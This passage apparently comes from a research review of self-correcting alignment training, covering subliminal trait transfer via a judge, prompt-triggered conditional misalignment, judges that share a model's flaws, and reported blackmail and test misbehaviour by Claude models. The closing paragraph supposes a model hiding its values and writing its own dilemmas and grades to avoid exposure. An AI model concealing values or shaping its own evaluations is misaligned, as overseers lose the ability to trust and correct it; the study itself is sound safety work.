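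A judge can also pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own outputs could still pick up a hidden trait from a judge that did nothing but score them. Suppose that making one list of numbers more likely also makes the student slightly more likely to favour owls, because both depend on the same weights. If a judge that favours owls tends to give such lists higher scores, many small updates add up. Deliberative alignment and SIGMA both use a model's scores as a reward, so in principle they could pass on traits in the same way.

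Misconduct can also stay hidden until a particular prompt brings it out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models trained on bad behaviour under a prompt that asked for it, a method meant to stop them from behaving badly elsewhere. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was given that prompt again, it gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time if it had been trained on final answers alone. Including the reasoning in the training text helped here too, lowering the rate to 3.1%.

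### Whether a model with flawed values can correct itself

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than a fifth of the tests that tempted it to, yet it wrote the training data that nearly eliminated the problem. Qwen3.6-27B started from a worse position and improved even more, and it also graded its own answers. Both models behaved badly by default but could recognise better conduct when given principles, and training made that conduct more common. Lee and colleagues similarly used an instruction to elicit refusals that their models seldom gave without it.

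The method is much weaker when a model's judgement is faulty, because the same mistake can affect the answers, revisions and marks. Kutasov and colleagues saw this when they chose training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF. The results were worse than with a judge told to look for the bad behaviour. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of what was appropriate in those situations.

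In an invented example, 80 of 100 answers are good, 10 have a flaw that the judge usually recognises, and 10 have a flaw that the judge shares. The judge rejects nine of the first flawed group but only one of the second. Of the 90 answers left, ten are flawed, nine of them with the shared flaw. The data is cleaner overall, but training on it will do little about the shared flaw, even though the judge's scores will suggest that the problem has almost gone.

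People at Anthropic supplied what the models could not: they noticed the blackmail, wrote the constitution, rejected Opus 4 as a writer, and measured progress with tests that did not resemble the advice data. The principles also determined how the models changed, since Maiya and colleagues' procedure produced a loving character from one constitution and a malicious one from another. If the principles are wrong or incomplete, the training gives the model no sign of it.

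None of these experiments used a model that was hiding its values. Such a model could write good answers whenever its prompt included a constitution and still behave differently in use. If it also wrote the dilemmas and graded the answers, it could leave out the situations that would expose it. A developer would need an independently developed judge and tests that the model did not help write.
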